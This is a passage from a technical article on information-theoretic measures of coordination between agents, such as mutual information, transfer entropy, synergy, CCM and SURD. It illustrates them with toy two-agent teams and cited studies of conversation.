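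The hidden-bit team also shows that the wrong shuffle can hide real dependence. Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and compared the real score with the shuffled one. In the hidden-bit team, each agent repeats the same action throughout an episode, so this shuffle changes nothing. The shuffled data would also score 1 bit, and subtracting that from the real score would leave zero. Pairing agent 1's record from one episode with agent 2's record from another would remove the dependence, so the full bit would remain after subtraction.

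The hidden-bit team's lagged score could also be mistaken for influence, since it is 1 bit in both directions. Transfer entropy avoids this mistake because agent 2's last action already predicts its next one perfectly, so agent 1's past adds no information.

### Two strangers with one bit of synergy

The coin team and the scored coin team behave identically and differ only in whether score is kept. One agent's action alone gives no information about whether the team earned a point, but the two actions together determine it. The whole bit of information about the point is therefore synergy under any redundancy measure that allows no negative parts.

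In this game, coordination would *reduce* the synergy. Suppose each agent plays heads half the time, and their actions match with probability $q$ whichever side agent 1 plays. Then

$$I(A_1;A_2)=1-h(q),\qquad \text{synergy about whether they match}=h(q)$$

The mutual information and the synergy always add up to 1 bit. If we score agent 2 in the copying team on whether it reproduced agent 1's last toss, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the synergy is 0.47 bits. If agent 2 never made a mistake, it would earn the point every time. The score would never vary, so the actions would provide no information about it and the synergy would be zero.

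So agents can have a high synergy score even when their success is still a matter of luck. Two people tossing coins independently would meet the condition that Riedl and Rosas propose for calling a system's behaviour emergent, if someone paid them whenever their coins landed differently.

Conditioning on the score can also make agents that ignore each other look perfectly dependent. Among the steps that earned a point, agent 2's action is always the opposite of agent 1's, so a researcher who looked only at those steps would measure 1 bit of mutual information.

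### Responses that the record doesn't contain

Only the copying team reacts when an experimenter overrides agent 1, so this intervention identifies the one team whose members respond to each other. It can't distinguish the coin team from the three teams that match perfectly.

Forcing an agent's action can, however, reveal a response that never shows up in normal play. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1, but agent 1 always plays heads. The record looks the same as the convention team's, and the average influence reward is also zero. If an experimenter forces agent 1 to play tails, agent 2 will follow, though in a trained network the reaction to an unfamiliar input might be an accident.

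Changing one agent at a time can also miss a joint effect. In the scored coin team, forcing agent 1 to play heads leaves the chance of a point at 50%, because agent 2 is still tossing a coin. Forcing both agents' actions determines the score. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) handles such cases by decomposing the effects of interventions instead of the information in recorded data. The method separates synergistic from redundant causes in systems including logic gates and language models. As with the ordinary decomposition, the number of terms grows fast and the definition of redundancy is disputed.

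### Data, policies and control

The measures also differ in what a researcher must have in order to compute them:

| Measure | What it needs | Teams it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Same-step mutual information | Trajectories | Signal; hidden-bit, across episodes |
| Transfer entropy | Trajectories, plus records of any common causes | Copying |
| CCM | Long trajectories from a mainly deterministic system | Not applicable |
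| Goal information and MAVEN's objective | A known goal or code, with policies or trajectories for each | Hidden-bit, if the researcher knows the bit |
| Social influence | The partner's policy or a good model of it, and its other inputs | Copying |
| Intervention | Control over an agent's actions or a partner's inputs | Copying |
| Synergy | Trajectories, a target and usually a redundancy measure | Scored coin |

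The convention team doesn't appear in the last column at all, though simply counting matches would detect it.

CCM isn't applicable because all six teams produce series that are either random or constant. In the convention team, and in any single episode of the hidden-bit team, the actions never vary, so their correlation with anything is undefined. In the signal team, the two series are identical. Each agent's history gives a perfect estimate of the other's action as soon as the library contains a few examples, so more data can't improve the estimates. For the copying team, as we saw, plain cross mapping indicates the wrong direction. These problems aren't evidence against CCM in the systems it was designed for.

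Access to policies can remove the need for estimates. In the copying team, agent 2's action probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and anyone who can read them can calculate the 0.53 bits without recording any steps. In a larger environment, that person would still need to sample the situations the agents encounter. Anyone who has only trajectories must estimate the probabilities by counting, which introduces errors.

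### How two unrelated agents score 0.115 bits

Suppose two agents independently choose one of five actions at random, and we record 100 steps. There are 25 possible pairs of actions, so each should occur four times. By chance, some will occur seven times and others once. If we put these frequencies into the formula for mutual information, it treats the accidents as dependence. The result can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel out over repeated experiments. If one agent has $k_1$ actions and the other $k_2$, the average estimate over $N$ steps is approximately

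$$\frac{(k_1-1)(k_2-1)}{2N\ln 2}=\frac{4\times4}{200\times0.693}\approx0.115\text{ bits}$$

The formula comes from a standard result in statistics. For independent variables, the estimate multiplied by $2N\ln 2$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $(k_1-1)(k_2-1)$ degrees of freedom, and the mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom. By the same approximation, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated agents would score above 0.19 bits.

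With 1,000 steps, the average falls to 0.012 bits. But it rises quickly as the measure includes more variables. Conditioning on an observation with ten possible values splits the data into ten smaller tables, so we need ten times as many steps to keep the same error. If we compare one agent's action with the joint action of four team-mates, the joint action has 625 possible values. With 1,000 steps, the formula gives 1.8 bits, although the true value is zero and the maximum is 2.3. The formula is a crude approximation with so little data, but the estimate would clearly be useless.

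The $N$ in the formula is the number of *independent* observations, which may be much smaller than the number of steps. Suppose two unrelated agents each toss a coin at the same time, once every ten steps, and repeat the result until the next toss. Then 100 steps contain only ten independent observations. The estimate averages 0.08 bits, as it does for ten coin tosses, but the formula with $N=100$ gives 0.007. For the hidden-bit team, $N$ is the number of episodes, however long they last.

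### Corrections and permutation tests

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected error. Estimates for unrelated agents then average about zero, so many of them are negative. Mutual information itself cannot be negative, but replacing the negative estimates with zero pushes the average up again. The correction can also subtract too much when trained agents never use some of their five actions, so the formula should count only the actions they use.

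A *permutation test* estimates the error from the data instead:

1. Estimate the mutual information from the real record.
2. Shuffle agent 2's record to break its link with agent 1's, and estimate the mutual information again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Find the share of all 1,000 estimates, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. This share is the $p$-value.

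The average score over the shuffled records also estimates the bias, which we can subtract from the real score. The test is fair only if shuffling preserves the patterns in each agent's own behavior. If we individually shuffle the steps of the two agents that repeat each toss for ten steps, the shuffled record looks as if it contained 100 independent observations. The baseline is then far too low, and unrelated agents often appear to be dependent. Shifting one agent's whole record in time, or swapping records between episodes, avoids this problem. The choice between those two methods also matters, as the hidden-bit team illustrates.

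As with CCM's surrogate data, a small $p$-value is evidence against chance but not against a common cause.

### Large amounts that samples can't guarantee

With little data, weak dependence is easy to overestimate. Very strong dependence has a different problem, which is that no method can guarantee it from a reasonable number of samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. They prove that, with at least 50 samples, the bound will be no higher than

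$$2\ln N+5$$

with a probability of at least 96%. The result is in *nats*, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 1,000 samples, the limit is about 27 bits.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so we can't guarantee high mutual information without also guaranteeing high entropy. If we record 1,000 trajectories and they all differ, there could be infinitely many possible trajectories or only a hundred million or so, since we would probably see no repeats in either case. The sample can't rule out the smaller number, so we can't safely guarantee more entropy than that number allows.

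The limit matters for long trajectories or text, but not for single actions. Two agents with five actions each can share at most 2.3 bits, and MAVEN's 16 codes can convey at most 4 bits. By contrast, McAllester and Stratos estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits. By their theorem, guaranteeing that figure would take around $10^{17}$ pairs.

Their method produces an estimate without the guarantee. It trains one model to predict the first variable alone and another to predict it from the second variable, then subtracts the second model's uncertainty from the first's. In a test where the true value was 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, whereas methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. Even when the true value was only 4.1 nats, none of the lower-bound methods gave more than 2.8. These are best cases, because the researchers tuned every method's settings using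 the true value, which would be unknown in practice. Shuffling the pairs of articles gave −2.4 bits, close enough to zero to suggest that the 120 bits weren't an artefact.

A more ordinary danger for a measure like MAVEN's is that a large enough discriminator, trained on 100 recorded episodes, could memorise which code went with which episode. The bound computed on those same episodes would then come out at almost 4 bits, even if the codes had no effect on the agents. The bound therefore has to be computed on episodes that were not used to train the discriminator.

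### A benchmark of seventeen systems

Most of the methods in this field have been tested by their inventors on systems of their own choosing. A broader comparison comes from Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*. They ran five methods on 17 systems, including simulated species, chaotic equations and turbulent air, and checked whether each method found the right links:

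| Method | Systems with the right links |
|---|---|
| SURD (the researchers' own method) | 17 |
| Conditional transfer entropy | 14 |
| PCMCI | 10 |
| CCM | 6 |
| Conditional Granger causality | 5 |

The two conditional methods account for all the other recorded variables. PCMCI first narrows down the likely causes of each variable, then tests whether two variables are still dependent given those causes.

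CCM scored low partly because of how Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues used it. They accepted a link only if the correlation approached 1, whereas Sugihara and colleagues required only that it be above zero and rise to a plateau. None of the links between temperature and fish in the sardine study would have met the stricter criterion. Several of the systems are also driven by random noise, which CCM isn't designed for, and the benchmark left out later versions of CCM that allow for time delays. CCM did find the right links in both versions of the coupled logistic maps, the kind of system it was designed for.

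The counts are somewhat uncertain because the paper's main table conflicts with its supplement. The main table marks CCM as failing when logistic maps synchronise, but a table in the supplement marks it as correct in two of three strongly coupled cases. The main table also marks PCMCI as correct on both versions of a pair of chaotic systems, but according to the supplement it failed completely on them.

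All three failures of conditional transfer entropy occurred where some variables were copies, or near copies, of one another. Suppose two agents always move in unison and a third copies them one step later. Once we know what one leader did, the other's action doesn't help predict the follower's, so the conditional transfer entropy from each leader to the follower is zero. Conditioning on the rest of the team normally prevents false links, but in a tightly coordinated team it can also remove real ones.

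### What SURD makes of the toy teams

SURD avoids this by listing shared information separately. For each value of a target variable, it calculates how informative each source is alone and ranks the sources. The information that even the weakest source provides counts as redundant, and the information that the best source provides beyond the second-best counts as unique. Any further gain from combining sources is synergy. SURD then averages the results over the target's values. It also reports a *causality leak*, the uncertainty about the target that remains once all the sources are known.

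The target in both teams is agent 2's next action. In the copying team, agent 1's action provides 0.53 bits of unique information about it, and the leak is 0.47 bits. In the hidden-bit team, across episodes, either agent's current action is enough to predict agent 2's next one exactly, so SURD gives 1 bit of redundant "causality" even though agent 1 has no effect on agent 2. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, in a similar case, that redundancy needn't mean that changing one variable would change the other.

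They also suggest that the leak makes it less important to record every common cause, because it measures the effect of unobserved variables. The toy teams give reason to doubt this. The copying team's leak of 0.47 bits comes from agent 2's random mistakes, not from anything hidden, and the lamp team described at the start has exactly the same leak. If the lamp team's agent 2 never misread the lamp, the leak would be zero and SURD would attribute the whole bit to agent 1. A hidden common cause can therefore lead SURD to report a link that doesn't exist, with no leak to indicate the error.

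The method can estimate the probabilities with much less data than the benchmark's simulations, which ran for up to 100 million steps. In one test system, fitting a smooth curve to the data instead of counting brought the error below 5% with a few hundred samples. But none of the 17 systems contains agents that learn, so the ranking may not hold for trained teams.

### Coordination between people

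Researchers who study people have most of the same problems and fewer ways to work around them, since they can't read a person's policy or rerun a conversation from the same starting point. *Towards an informational account of interpersonal coordination* (Chidichimo, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) proposes information theory as a common framework for this work, from brain activity to language. The paper argues that the field has too few tools and no standard method, and that information theory can detect nonlinear dependence and interactions among more than two variables without assuming a model of how people interact.

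The six teams support the first part of that argument, since correlation would miss the scored coin team's synergy. But a common unit doesn't make scores comparable, because the signal team and the scored coin team each have 1 bit on some measure and only one of them is coordinated.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), which shares two authors with the review, applies such measures to conversation. It estimates transfer entropy as the improvement in a language model's predictions of what one speaker says next when the model is also given the other speaker's earlier words. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the score averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction.

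Goodall and colleagues also measured how much information about a student essay's claim is shared by two of its premises. This redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token for real pairings and 0.12 for shuffled ones, so roughly a fifth of the raw score would remain even if the texts were unrelated. They also applied the formula behind Riedl's practical criterion to the premises, and the result fell from −0.34 with two premises to −1.41 with four. They interpret this as a shift towards redundancy, but some of the fall occurs because the formula subtracts shared information again for every extra premise, so such a score shouldn't be used to compare groups of different sizes.

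More influence does not necessarily mean better coordination. In the study of therapy sessions, the score for influence from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in the 23 sessions that experts had rated as low quality, but only 0.76 in the 110 rated as high quality, perhaps because good therapists were following the client's lead.
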